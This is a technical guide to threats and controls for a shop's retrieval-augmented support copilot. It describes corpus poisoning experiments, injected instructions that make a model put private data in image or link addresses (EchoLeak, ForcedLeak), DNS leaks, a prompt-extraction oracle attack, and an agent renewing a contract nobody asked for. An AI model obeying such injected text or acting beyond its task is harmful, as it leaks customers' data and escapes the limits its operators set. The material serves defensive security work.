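When a customer asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a vector and the index returns the chunks with the nearest vectors. The similarity scores don't depend on who is asking, so the software has to apply permissions separately.

The copilot has to check permissions before any retrieved text enters the prompt. Once another customer's ticket is in there, the only protection left is an instruction not to repeat it, which the model may not follow and a hostile passage may override. The ticket has also already gone to the model's supplier. Even an answer that quotes nothing could reveal that another customer got a refund for the same fault. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a similar reason for checking permissions again just before retrieved text goes to the model: ordinary permission rules can hardly constrain what the model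 writes afterwards.

The software can filter before the search, so that it ranks only permitted documents, or after the search, by discarding forbidden documents from the results. Suppose the index holds a returns article and two tickets about broken kettles, one from Ana and one from Ben. Each customer may read the article and their own ticket. The orchestrator puts the two best matches into the prompt. When either customer asks whether they can return a broken kettle, Ben's ticket scores 0.91, Ana's scores 0.88 and the article scores 0.80.

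| Filter | Documents in Ana's prompt | Documents in Ben's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ben's ticket, Ana's ticket | Ben's ticket, Ana's ticket |
| After the search | Ana's ticket | Ben's ticket |
| Before the search | Ana's ticket, returns article | Ben's ticket, returns article |

Without a filter, each customer's prompt contains the other's ticket. Filtering after the search prevents that, but one of the two search results is then a ticket that the software discards, so the article that answers the question never reaches the prompt. The shop could fetch 50 results and filter those, but in an index with thousands of kettle tickets, Ana might still get nothing. Filtering before the search gives both customers the documents they need.

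Filtering after the search is also less secure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates it as not enough on its own, because the search has already returned the forbidden text and a single faulty filter could pass it to the model. Its example system, for an insurance claims officer, filters by metadata before the search, checks the results again afterwards, and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate index. At the shop, the second check would be most useful if it looked up current permissions in the help desk. If an employee corrected the owner of a misfiled ticket an hour ago, the index may still have the old label, which only a live check would catch.

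The filter also needs the right identity, which the orchestrator should take from the customer's signed-in session. If the model can fill in the customer number in the search request, Ana could get Ben's tickets by claiming to be Ben.

Teams can enforce permissions with metadata filters, with separate indexes or at a gateway in front of the database. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) notes that all of these need up-to-date authorisation data at the moment of retrieval. Another option is row-level security, in which the database applies the permission rules to every query. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a test in which this reduced leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two leaks, which is weak evidence. A better argument for row-level security is that it still works when a programmer forgets to add a filter, though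 it can't correct a wrong label.

Filters that use AI to judge access are less dependable. *ARBITER* (2025) tested one on synthetic roles and documents and reached 85% accuracy. Such a filter might be useful as an extra layer, but the shop knows exactly who owns each ticket, so it doesn't need AI to judge access.

Permission filtering also limits prompt injection. If customers' searches cover only published articles and their own tickets, a hostile ticket can't get into anyone else's prompt. The shop can then no longer use Ben's solved problem to answer Ana, unless an employee writes it up as an article. If the help desk files emails by the sender's address without verifying it, an attacker could still forge an email from Ana and have it filed as one of her tickets.

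The shop should also log these decisions. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing company AI systems, has the software record the query, the user's identity, the permission decision and its reason, and the ID and version of each source. If an employee later discovers a poisoned article, the shop can use the log to find which customers received answers based on it.

### How few planted documents are enough

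A permission filter does not stop a poisoned article that everyone may read. Such an article can do harm only if the search selects it. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. They used 300 questions on a collection of 5,183 scientific documents (SciFact) and 323 questions on a collection of 3,633 medical documents (NFCorpus). For each question, they planted five documents that contained the question followed by an injected instruction. The planted documents made up 0.10% of the first collection and 0.14% of the second. They scored how well the search ranked relevant documents in its top ten on a scale from 0 to 1.

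| Result with combined keyword and semantic search | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score before planting | 0.465 | 0.267 |
| Ranking score with five planted documents | 0.183 | 0.160 |
| Questions with a planted document in the top ten | 100% | 91% |
| The same, with only one planted document | 100% | 89% |

The planted documents ranked high mainly because they repeated the question, and leaving out the injected instruction changed the ranking score by less than 0.04. Attackers don't need the question's exact wording. Among 162 longer SciFact questions, planted documents that shared only two randomly chosen words with the question reached the top ten 39.5% of the time, and those that shared four words did so 89.5% of the time. Customers of an online shop ask much more predictable questions than scientists do, so an attacker could probably guess enough words.

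Sung and colleagues also tried rejecting documents that contained nearly all of the question's important words. This stopped documents that copied whole questions, but it halved the ranking score on NFCorpus even with no planted documents. Documents with four of the words still reached the top ten for 78% of SciFact questions. A stricter threshold reduced that to about 5% but made the search almost useless, with a score of 0.082. A help article about returning a broken kettle naturally contains the words "return", "broken" and "kettle", so a filter like this would reject many of the shop's best articles.

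The experiment stopped at the search results, so it can't show how many answers would have changed. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) did measure answers. In a simple system, three older attacks produced the attacker's chosen answer 84% to 96% of the time. The researchers then split the documents into chunks and added a reranker, a second model that rescores the search results. Success fell to between 12% and 37%, partly because chunking broke up the hostile text. But an attack they designed with chunking and reranking in mind succeeded more than 88% of the time. Reranking may be worth having for better answers, but the shop shouldn't rely on it to stop a determined attacker.

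### Augmentation

Anyone who wrote a retrieved chunk can now influence the prompt, and the model may follow instructions or accept false statements in that chunk.

Microsoft (2025) defends against injected instructions with Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, for example by placing a special character between all its words, and tells the model not to obey it. A separate classifier, Prompt Shields, looks for injected instructions before they reach the model. Microsoft describes both as probabilistic defences, which make attacks less likely to work but can miss some. It prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, and it designs its systems assuming that some injections will succeed.

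Marking text as untrusted doesn't help much against a false returns policy, because the model is supposed to use the facts in retrieved text. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested adding a warning that some of the evidence could be unreliable. They used 100 questions from each of two public datasets, with one poisoned passage per question. With the warning, the number of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim, as judged by a second model, rose from 35 to 61 on the first dataset and from 42 to 55 on the second. Software that filtered the passages and resolved conflicts between them, adapted from a system called TrustRAG, reduced the number to 11 and 7.

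Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote the answers, so a current model might respond to the warning differently. The result is still a good reason to test a warning before counting it as a control. Detection can also fail when more passages are poisoned. In the same study, a detector based on retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 bad answers when the prompt contained one poisoned passage, but none when it contained five. The detector seems to have relied on one passage standing out from the others, which didn't happen when five were poisoned.

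The shop can limit the damage by including only the few chunks needed to answer a question. It could also answer questions about return deadlines from a single approved article and exclude tickets, since the shop should not treat a customer's ticket as a source for its policy.

### Generation and display

Displaying the model's reply in the chat page can send data out even though the copilot has no tools. Many chat pages accept Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, links and images. An injected instruction can make the model write a Markdown image whose web address points to the attacker's server and ends with private data. The customer's browser requests that address to display the image, and the data appears in the server's log. The customer doesn't have to click anything, but might notice a broken image.

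A link works the same way, except that somebody has to click it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot from February 2024 in which a malicious email caused the assistant to collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon had a similar problem with its business assistant, Amazon Q, and solved it by no longer displaying links.

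The most dependable control is for the chat page to ignore every web address the model writes. The help desk needs the same rule, because employees read old conversations there. The chat page can still link to help articles if the orchestrator builds the links from the IDs of the retrieved documents. A browser setting called a content security policy adds further protection by listing the domains from which the page may load images.

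However, a browser setting only controls the browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an attack called ShadowLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research agent itself visit the attacker's address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so software monitoring the victim's computer could have missed it. The shop would have a related problem if its own server fetched previews of links in the chat.

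### EchoLeak

The EchoLeak vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) combined several of these failures in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and the details became public that June. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it worked.

The attacker sent an employee a long email. It contained many short sections on common workplace topics, each with the same instructions, so that a question on any of them was likely to retrieve part of the email. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of these topics, that part went into the prompt alongside the employee's own data. The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in the prompt and put it in the address of an image. The employee's browser then tried to load the image.

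| Boundary the attack crossed | Microsoft's control | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| From an outsider's email into the prompt | A classifier for injected instructions | The email addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| From the model's output to the chat page | A filter that removed outside links | The filter missed a less common way of writing links and images |
| From the browser to the attacker's server | A list of domains allowed to supply images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address given to it |

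A further boundary, inside the prompt, had no effective control, so text from a stranger could direct the model to the employee's private data. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to an unprivileged program getting a privileged one to reach data for it, which is the confused deputy problem again. Permission filtering would not have helped, because Copilot was entitled to read everything it used.

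Microsoft's vulnerability record, reproduced in GCVE (2025), describes the flaw as "Ai command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to Microsoft's notice, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the company had fully fixed the problem, users did not need to act and nobody had exploited it.

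In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) review the controls that might have broken the attack chain, using public information and no experiments of their own. They argue that the attack "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects, but in their table of controls they mark that measure as failing against theft without a click. The measure would also make Copilot less useful to anyone whose projects involve people outside the company. According to the table, a strict list of image domains would stop the automatic leak.

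That list would have had to exclude every service that fetches content from other addresses, which is hard to guarantee for a company with as many services as Microsoft. Refusing to load any image whose address the model wrote would have been simpler, and it would have stopped the automatic leak however the attacker phrased the email. Microsoft would have had to treat links the same way to stop the version that relied on a click.

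Fixing one route doesn't close the others. Microsoft's notice *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (June 2026) reports another command injection flaw that could disclose information from the same product. The three ReLeak attacks followed in December.

### When a check fails

Any of these controls can fail, and developers often choose a fallback that keeps the copilot answering. If the permission service doesn't respond, the orchestrator might search without a filter. If the filtered search finds nothing, it might search the whole index. The software might also treat a chunk with no owner label as public. Each fallback turns an ordinary fault into a leak that an attacker may be able to trigger by overloading the service.

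The safe alternative is to fail closed, which means denying access whenever a check can't finish. *ARACDE* (2026) tested this in a database plugin that asks an outside service for permission decisions. Whether the service timed out, crashed, returned malformed replies or lost its connection, the plugin left the database's own refusal in place. The shop can run a similar test by switching off each check in turn and asking the copilot for another customer's ticket.

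Failing closed protects private data, but it doesn't prevent wrong answers. If the document store is down and the orchestrator calls the model anyway, the model may produce a plausible return deadline from its training data. The copilot should tell the customer it can't check the policy right now and offer to pass the question to an employee.

### The support copilot's retrieval threats

The shop's team can add these rows to its threat model if it keeps tickets in the corpus but limits each customer to their own tickets.

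| Threat | Precondition | Control | Where the shop enforces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket carries instructions into another customer's prompt | The search covers other people's tickets, or an attacker can forge a sender | Search only published articles and the customer's own tickets; verify senders | Document store; help desk | Hostile text that customers paste in or forward themselves |
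| An article states a false policy | Someone has a staff login, or an employee makes a mistake | A second employee approves each change | Help desk | Errors that both employees miss |
| Someone alters the index directly | Write access to the document store | Only the indexing job can write; regular comparison with the source | Document store; indexing job | Changes made since the last comparison |
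| An answer reveals another customer's details | Chunks have missing or outdated owner labels | Filter before the search; check current permissions afterwards | Document store; orchestrator | Tickets with the wrong owner at the help desk |
| A thief recovers text from vectors | Access to the vectors or a backup | Protect vectors like tickets; remove contact details before embedding | Indexing job; document store; backups | Misuse by administrators |
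| The copilot quotes a deleted document | The deletion doesn't reach the index | Immediate deletion and a nightly comparison of IDs | Indexing job | Copies in the chat log and backups |
| A link or image sends data out | A page displays addresses that the model wrote | Ignore those addresses; build article links from document IDs | Chat page and help desk (ignoring addresses); orchestrator (building links) | Data in the visible text of an answer |
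| A failed check exposes tickets | The software continues without the check | Deny access; never retry without the filter | Orchestrator; document store | Customers get no answer during a fault |

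## Threats and controls when the copilot can reach backend systems

The shop now connects its copilot to the order API, first to look up orders and later to pay refunds. The team has to decide which actions the API will perform for the copilot, and on whose authority.

### One refund from proposal to payment

Suppose Ana writes in the chat that the kettle in order 5512 arrived broken and that she wants her money back.

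| Step | What happens | What the shop can check |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The model receives Ana's message and a description of each tool, and outputs a request to refund £40 on order 5512 | Nothing yet, because the request is only text |
| Parsing | The orchestrator reads the request | Arguments: does the tool exist, is the order number in the right format, is the amount below the limit? |
| Sending | The orchestrator attaches a credential and calls the order API | Identity: does the credential come from Ana's signed-in session? |
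| Decision | The order API looks up the order | Permission: does Ana own the order, what did she pay, and has the shop already refunded it? |
| Reply | The API's response goes into the prompt for the model's next output | Content: does the response include more than the answer needs? |

The permission check belongs in the order API. The orchestrator could make the same check, but that would protect only the calls that go through it, and a programmer could forget the check when adding a tool. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so that payment systems enforce payment limits. A prompt instruction to refund only the customer's own orders is not a permission check.

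### Whose rights the copilot uses

The API can check a user's permissions only if the request identifies that user. With a shared service account, which is the easiest option to build, the orchestrator logs in to the API as "copilot" no matter who is chatting. The account can read every order because any customer might ask about one. Ana's and Ben's requests reach the API under the same identity, so only a filter in the orchestrator keeps their orders apart. This makes the copilot a confused deputy. OWASP also warns that software accounts may lack the oversight that comes with a person's login session.

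With delegated rights, the orchestrator sends the API a token showing that Ana is signed in and that the copilot is acting for her. The API applies the same rules as on Ana's account page, where she can't see Ben's orders. But the copilot can then do everything Ana can, perhaps including changing her delivery address, even if she only asked where her parcel was. An employee's rights are a bigger problem, since help-desk staff may be able to open every order in the shop.

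OpenAI recommends giving the agent its own identity. Each request creates a task token tied to the user and the running software. The software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials that work for one resource and one action. For Ana's question, the credential might let the copilot read order 5512 for five minutes. The API's log would show both Ana and the copilot.

The protection a narrow credential gives depends on how its limits are set. If the orchestrator takes the order number from the model's output, an injected instruction can choose which order the credential covers. The order number should come from the order Ana selected on the page, or the API should issue credentials only for orders she owns. If the API checks the agent's identity but not the user's, the agent's identity is in effect a shared account. OWASP warns that an attacker who steals a persistent agent identity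 can call APIs for a long time without going through the conversation or its safeguards.

The table shows what happens when hostile text makes the model request an order.

| Injected request | Shared account | User's delegated rights | Agent identity limited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's order, in Ana's chat | Succeeds unless the orchestrator's filter stops it | Fails | Fails |
| Ana's older orders, in her chat about order 5512 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
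| Ben's order, while an employee has the copilot summarise Ana's ticket | Succeeds | Succeeds, because the employee may read every order | Fails if the task covers only Ana |
| Order 5512, in Ana's chat about it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The shop can't block the last request by changing which identity the copilot uses, because the copilot needs the same lookup to answer Ana. If the hostile text then makes the copilot put her address in a link, the shop has to rely on the chat page to ignore links written by the model.

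### Treating the model as an attacker

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a post from the security consultancy NCC Group, describes Models-As-Threat-Actors, a quick method for finding excessive access. The team treats the model as a potential attacker inside the diagram and asks what it could reach from there. The model shouldn't have access to anything the team wouldn't give an attacker.

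Its example resembles the shop. A server holds protected data behind a backend API, which both the language model and a frontend API can call. Users can reach only the frontend, which passes their messages to the model. An attacker might use the model to get data that the frontend would block, plant text that changes the answers other users receive, or poison the training data. The attacker might also target anything the model can access, such as secrets in the prompt, internal APIs and computing power.

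To apply this to the shop, the team can imagine that an attacker has taken the model's place and can send any tool request. With the shared account, the attacker can read the whole order database and refund every order in it, while with Ana's delegated rights they can only read her orders and claim the refunds the API would allow her. The team doesn't need to work out what text would make the model send these requests, so the result stays the same when the supplier releases a new model.

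Hiding the model's output doesn't remove the threat. nccdavid describes an "oracle attack" on an application that reports only whether a joke is funny. The attacker tells the model to answer "funny" if the first letter of its hidden prompt is in the first half of the alphabet. By asking more questions like this, the attacker recovers the prompt letter by letter. If the shop's copilot showed customers only "approved" or "refused", someone could extract a private order note the same way. Another attack makes the model produce badly formatted output, such as a table row with an extra comma, which the receiving software misreads. The orchestrator should reject a malformed refund request instead of trying to repair it.

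The method is a pessimistic thought exercise. Read strictly, it would forbid the shop from having a refund tool, because nobody would give one to an attacker. nccdavid accepts that a model with no access to anything has limited uses, and recommends restricting the model to what the end user could do. Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, draws on a survey of dozens of AI applications and complains that many developers instead treat guardrails (filters and instructions meant to keep a model in line) as a main control. This results in applications where users can gain each other's rights, or an administrator's.

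### Limiting what a request can do

Authorisation establishes that Ana may have a refund on order 5512. It doesn't stop the model from requesting one she never wanted.

The orchestrator should give the model only the tools this copilot needs and block calls to any others. OpenAI notes that searching tickets, changing records and sending messages carry different risks, even when the same service provides all of them. If the shop connects its help desk so the copilot can search tickets, the help desk's other functions should stay off.

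Tool arguments need similar limits, and it is safest not to let the model supply an argument at all. If every refund goes back to the original payment card, the tool needs no account number, and an injected instruction can't redirect the money. A fixed menu of refund reasons removes the free text that could end up in a confirmation email.

For lookups, the API can use a read-only database role limited to the columns the copilot needs. This prevents lookups from changing orders, whatever the model requests. It protects much less against disclosure, which often can't be undone.

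Spending limits matter most for refunds. Suppose the API lets the copilot pay up to £40 without an employee's approval. Someone with many accounts could claim £39 over and over, so the shop also limits automatic refunds to £800 a day in total. This also limits losses from the model's mistakes. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the worst outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision. For automatic refunds that is £800 a day, and the shop's managers can decide whether to accept that figure without knowing about prompt injection. However, if an attacker uses up the £800 by noon, genuine customers have to wait for an employee to approve their refunds.

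Order lookups also need a limit. Few customers ask about more than a handful of orders in one chat, so the API could refuse the twentieth lookup.

An agent can stay within its limits and still act outside its task. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. Such an agent needs a rule that a person must approve new commitments.

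Isolation limits the damage when other checks fail. The orchestrator could run in an environment that can contact the model's supplier, the document store, the order API and the chat log, but nothing else on the internet. The team also needs a way to stop an attack in progress. OpenAI advises being able to both stop a task and revoke its credentials, because stopping a task may leave its tokens valid in another service, and revoking a credential doesn't halt work that has already started.

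### Human confirmation

Some actions should require a person's approval. Ana can confirm a refund with a button on the chat page, which prevents an injected instruction from triggering one without her knowledge. The button doesn't prevent her from lying, so claims above £40 also go to an employee.

OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because the name of a familiar service isn't enough. The shop's orchestrator should fill in the approval screen from the request itself and the order database. If the model writes the summary, an injected instruction could make a £400 refund look like £40.

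People also stop reading prompts that they see all day. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call this confirmation fatigue. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guideline for limiting what agents can do, notes that a design that follows it can still fail, for example through a user "blindly confirming" a warning. An attacker can cause this fatigue deliberately, and OWASP lists overwhelming the human reviewer as a separate threat. It recommends automating low-risk decisions so that people can concentrate on high-risk anomalies. An employee who has approved 300 genuine refunds today will probably approve the next one too, so the £40 threshold makes the remaining reviews more reliable as well as saving time. The shop could test its reviewers by adding a few obviously bad requests to the queue and counting how many they reject.

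Approval comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. If the copilot reads a customer's file and drafts an email, an employee can refuse to send it. But the copilot has already read the file, and the contents could leak another way.

### Tool servers run by other companies

Many copilots get tools from other companies through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting a model to a server that provides tools. The shop might add a courier's server so that customers can track parcels. The server supplies a description of each tool, which the orchestrator puts in the prompt.

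A malicious server can hide instructions in its tool descriptions and use them to steal data (Chu, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*). *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that such a description can influence which tools the model chooses before any tool has run. Checking the tools' results would miss that influence.

A server can also change after the shop has approved it. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. The shop should keep a copy of the descriptions it reviewed and block anything new until an employee has reviewed it. The courier's server needs only a tracking number, and its credential shouldn't work on the order API. OWASP also recommends digitally signed components, which show who published the software. A signature doesn't stop an honest courier's server from passing on hostile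 text that a sender typed into a delivery note.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

Published injection filters have failed against attackers who adapt to them, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that models fine-tuned to resist injection also remain vulnerable to these attackers. Some designs therefore keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions.

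Willison proposed such an arrangement in 2023. A privileged model receives only the user's request and plans the work, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program.

Suppose an employee types, "Refund the order Ana complains about in her latest ticket." The privileged model writes a program that fetches the ticket, has the quarantined model extract the order number, and refunds that order. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program. If the ticket also contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the copilot doesn't carry it out, because the program has no step for sending email and the ticket's text never reaches the privileged model.

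The ticket could still supply the wrong order number. CaMeL deals with this by tagging every value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The interpreter checks these tags against a policy before each tool call. The shop's policy might refer a refund request to an employee whenever the order number came from a customer's text.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL without any such policies on systems where one agent delegates work to others. They ran 949 attacks on each model, with and without CaMeL.

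| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL's protection made the agents less useful, lowering the completion rate on a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before anyone has seen it.

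For recent models, these results support CaMeL less strongly than the averages suggest. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, so adding CaMeL would make a shop's GPT-5.5 copilot less useful with no measured gain in security. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark may lack strong enough attacks, since adaptive attackers in large tests have succeeded against every frontier model they tried. The choice depends on how much a determined attacker could gain. CaMeL is probably worth the trouble for a copilot that can read every customer's file, but may not be for one that can lose at most £800 a day.

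CaMeL's guarantee also failed when one agent gave instructions to another. In a demonstration, an orchestrating agent included a summary of job applicants' details in the instructions it gave to a notification agent. The summary included a line planted in the database. The notification agent treated its instructions as trusted and emailed the details to an outside address. A revised version, which sends instructions and data through separate channels, stopped every attack in the benchmark but lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

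Information-flow control applies the same idea of tagging data more generally. FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels each piece of data for confidentiality and for integrity, meaning how far the system can trust it. Once the planning model has read an untrusted email, the software treats whatever the model proposes next as untrusted too, and blocks consequential actions such as emailing an outsider. To avoid blocking too much, FIDES can keep untrusted data in variables that the planning model passes along without reading. A quarantined model can read that data and return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected instruction.

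FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of tasks and attacks for agents, when it enforced suitable policies. Attacks still worked when the policy checks were off. With the checks on and OpenAI's o1 as the model, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic planner.

Stricter rules can sharply reduce the number of tasks a copilot completes. The SPA system that Girrens and Wang built plans the whole task before any tool runs, and rejects the plan if untrusted data would drive a more sensitive action. Attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero, but turning on the information-flow checks reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks depend on outside data. In one of their examples, an agent retrieves a supplier's invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. Every step can be what the user wanted even if the account number on the invoice belongs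 to an attacker.

Refunds have the same difficulty. The shop pays them because customers write that something is broken, so a rule that customer text may never lead to a payment would end automatic refunds. A more workable rule is that the text can start a refund request, but the API or an employee decides whether to approve it using other facts, such as the delivery date and the customer's past claims.

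CaMeL and SPA both trust the user's own request. This suits a copilot for employees, but on the shop's website the user may be the attacker. If Ana asks for Ben's order herself, separating her request from untrusted data won't stop her, so the API's ownership check must.

Meta's Rule of Two requires no new architecture. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

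- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent must not act without supervision, which can be human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but it also covers harmful changes that send no data anywhere, such as a refund.

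The shop's refund copilot has all three properties. Meta describes a similar case, a public travel assistant that searches the web and knows its users' private details. The assistant has to ask for confirmation before booking or paying, and it can't visit web addresses it constructed itself. The shop could likewise have an employee approve every refund. Automatic refunds under £40 comply with the rule only if the API's ownership and spending checks count as reliable validation, which seems reasonable for a small sum. Meta offers no measurements to support the rule, and warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or misinformation caused by an injection.

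### ForcedLeak

A flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with customer records, shows how much harm read access can do. Researchers at Noma Labs reported the flaw, which they called ForcedLeak, to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*.

The attacker entered instructions for the AI in a public web form of the kind companies use to collect sales leads. Salesforce stored them with the lead. When Agentforce later processed that lead, it followed the instructions. It looked up the email addresses of leads and added an image to its message, with those addresses in the image's URL.

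Salesforce restricted which domains could supply images, but one of the allowed domains had expired and was for sale. Noma called this "a trusted exfiltration channel", as quoted by the news site Salesforce Ben. Salesforce regained control of the domain and on 8 September began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce. The company told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, that its patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Its alert, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), describes the list as protection "after a successful prompt injection".

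Blocking one route for sending data out does not reduce what the copilot can read when it follows an injected instruction. Delegated rights would probably not have helped, because an employee who works with leads can usually open many of them. A credential limited to the lead in question would have prevented the copilot from reading the other addresses.

Researchers soon found other ways to extract data from Agentforce. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) describes one that Capsule Security discovered and Salesforce has since patched. This attack also began with a public form. The hijacked agent fetched customer data with one tool and emailed it out with another. Claw Times reports that Capsule found no cap on how much data the attack could take.

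In September 2026, Poireault described SalesBleed in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. This set of weaknesses let data leak through DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. An attacker who controls a domain can receive stolen text inside a name that the victim's software looks up, even if the software never loads a page. A team that blocks outside web addresses therefore needs to restrict name lookups too.

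### The support copilot's backend threats

The shop's team can add these rows if it uses credentials limited to one task and sets the refund limits described above.

| Threat | Precondition | Control | Where the shop enforces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer gets someone else's order | The API doesn't check which customer is asking | A credential tied to the signed-in customer; an ownership check on every call | Orchestrator; order API | Attackers with a stolen customer login |
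| Hostile text in a ticket or delivery note causes extra lookups | The credential covers more than the current task | Credentials for one order; a limit on lookups | Order API | Exposure of the order under discussion |
| An injected instruction triggers a refund | The model reads untrusted text and can propose refunds | The customer confirms; money goes only to the original card | Chat page; order API | Customers who confirm without reading |
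| A customer lies to get a refund | The model's judgement is enough to approve a claim | Checks on delivery date and past claims; £40 and £800 limits; an employee reviews larger claims | Order API; help desk | Small false claims, up to £800 a day |
| An employee approves a bad refund out of habit | Too many routine requests | Review only larger claims; build the screen from order data; add test requests | Help desk; orchestrator | Convincing false claims |
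| Nobody can tell who requested a refund | The log shows only the copilot's account | Record the customer, the copilot, the request and the decision | Order API | Disputes about who was using the login |
| A courier's tool server supplies hostile instructions | Its descriptions reach the model unreviewed | Use reviewed copies; block changes; give the server its own narrow credential | Orchestrator | False tracking data and hostile text in results |
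| The orchestrator sends data to an attacker | It can contact any address on the internet | Allow only the services it needs; restrict name lookups | Network settings | Data that leaves through an allowed service |
| A thief uses the copilot's credential | The credential is valid for months | Short-lived credentials; a way to revoke them and stop running tasks | Credential service; order API | Misuse until the credential expires |

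## Matching controls to attack paths and scoring the remaining risk

The shop's two threat tables match each threat with a control, which makes gaps easy to spot. But an attack usually takes several steps, and the attacker can often take each step in more than one way, so blocking one way achieves little if another is open.

### Steps and routes

Suppose help-desk employees use the copilot to summarise tickets, and an attacker wants other customers' addresses. The attack requires three steps, which correspond to the lethal trifecta.

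| Necessary step | Possible routes |
|---|---|
| Hostile text reaches the model | A ticket; a delivery note; a result from the courier's tool server |
| The copilot reads other customers' orders | The order API, with the employee's rights |
| The addresses leave the shop | An image that the help desk loads; a link that an employee clicks; a refund reason that the shop copies into an email |

The attack works if at least one route is open in every row. If the team filters tickets for hostile instructions and stops the help desk from loading images, it addresses two threats on the list, but the attacker can still put the instructions in a delivery note and get the addresses out in a link. Limiting the credential to the ticket's customer would do more, because it closes the only route in the second row.

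An attack tree records this structure, with the harm at the top and the steps and routes below it. It also shows when several attacks depend on the same step, which makes that step a good place for a control. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes how MITRE looked for such choke points in real incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent.

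### How MATRA scores a tree

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) turns attack trees into risk scores. It adapts a risk assessment guide from NIST, the US standards agency, and starts with the harm.

The analyst draws a data-flow diagram, lists the assets and decides who or what might threaten them, including accidents. Attackers stay on the list only if they have a believable motive and a way to reach the system. The system's owner then rates how badly the business would be harmed if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Low means a quick recovery, Moderate means a recovery that takes extra resources, and High means major disruption or loss that may be permanent.

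Each serious harm becomes the top of a tree. Below it are the objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve, and below those are the routes through this particular system. Each route gets two ratings. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the route demands, so even a low-skilled attacker has a High fit for an easy route. Residual success likelihood is the chance that the route works despite the existing controls. A matrix combines the two into the route's likelihood:

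| Capability fit | Low residual likelihood | Moderate residual likelihood | High residual likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

For each objective, the analyst takes the highest likelihood among its routes, because the attacker can choose the easiest one. The analyst then takes the lowest result among the objectives, because the attack fails if any objective fails:

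*scenario likelihood = minimum across objectives (maximum across routes to that objective)*

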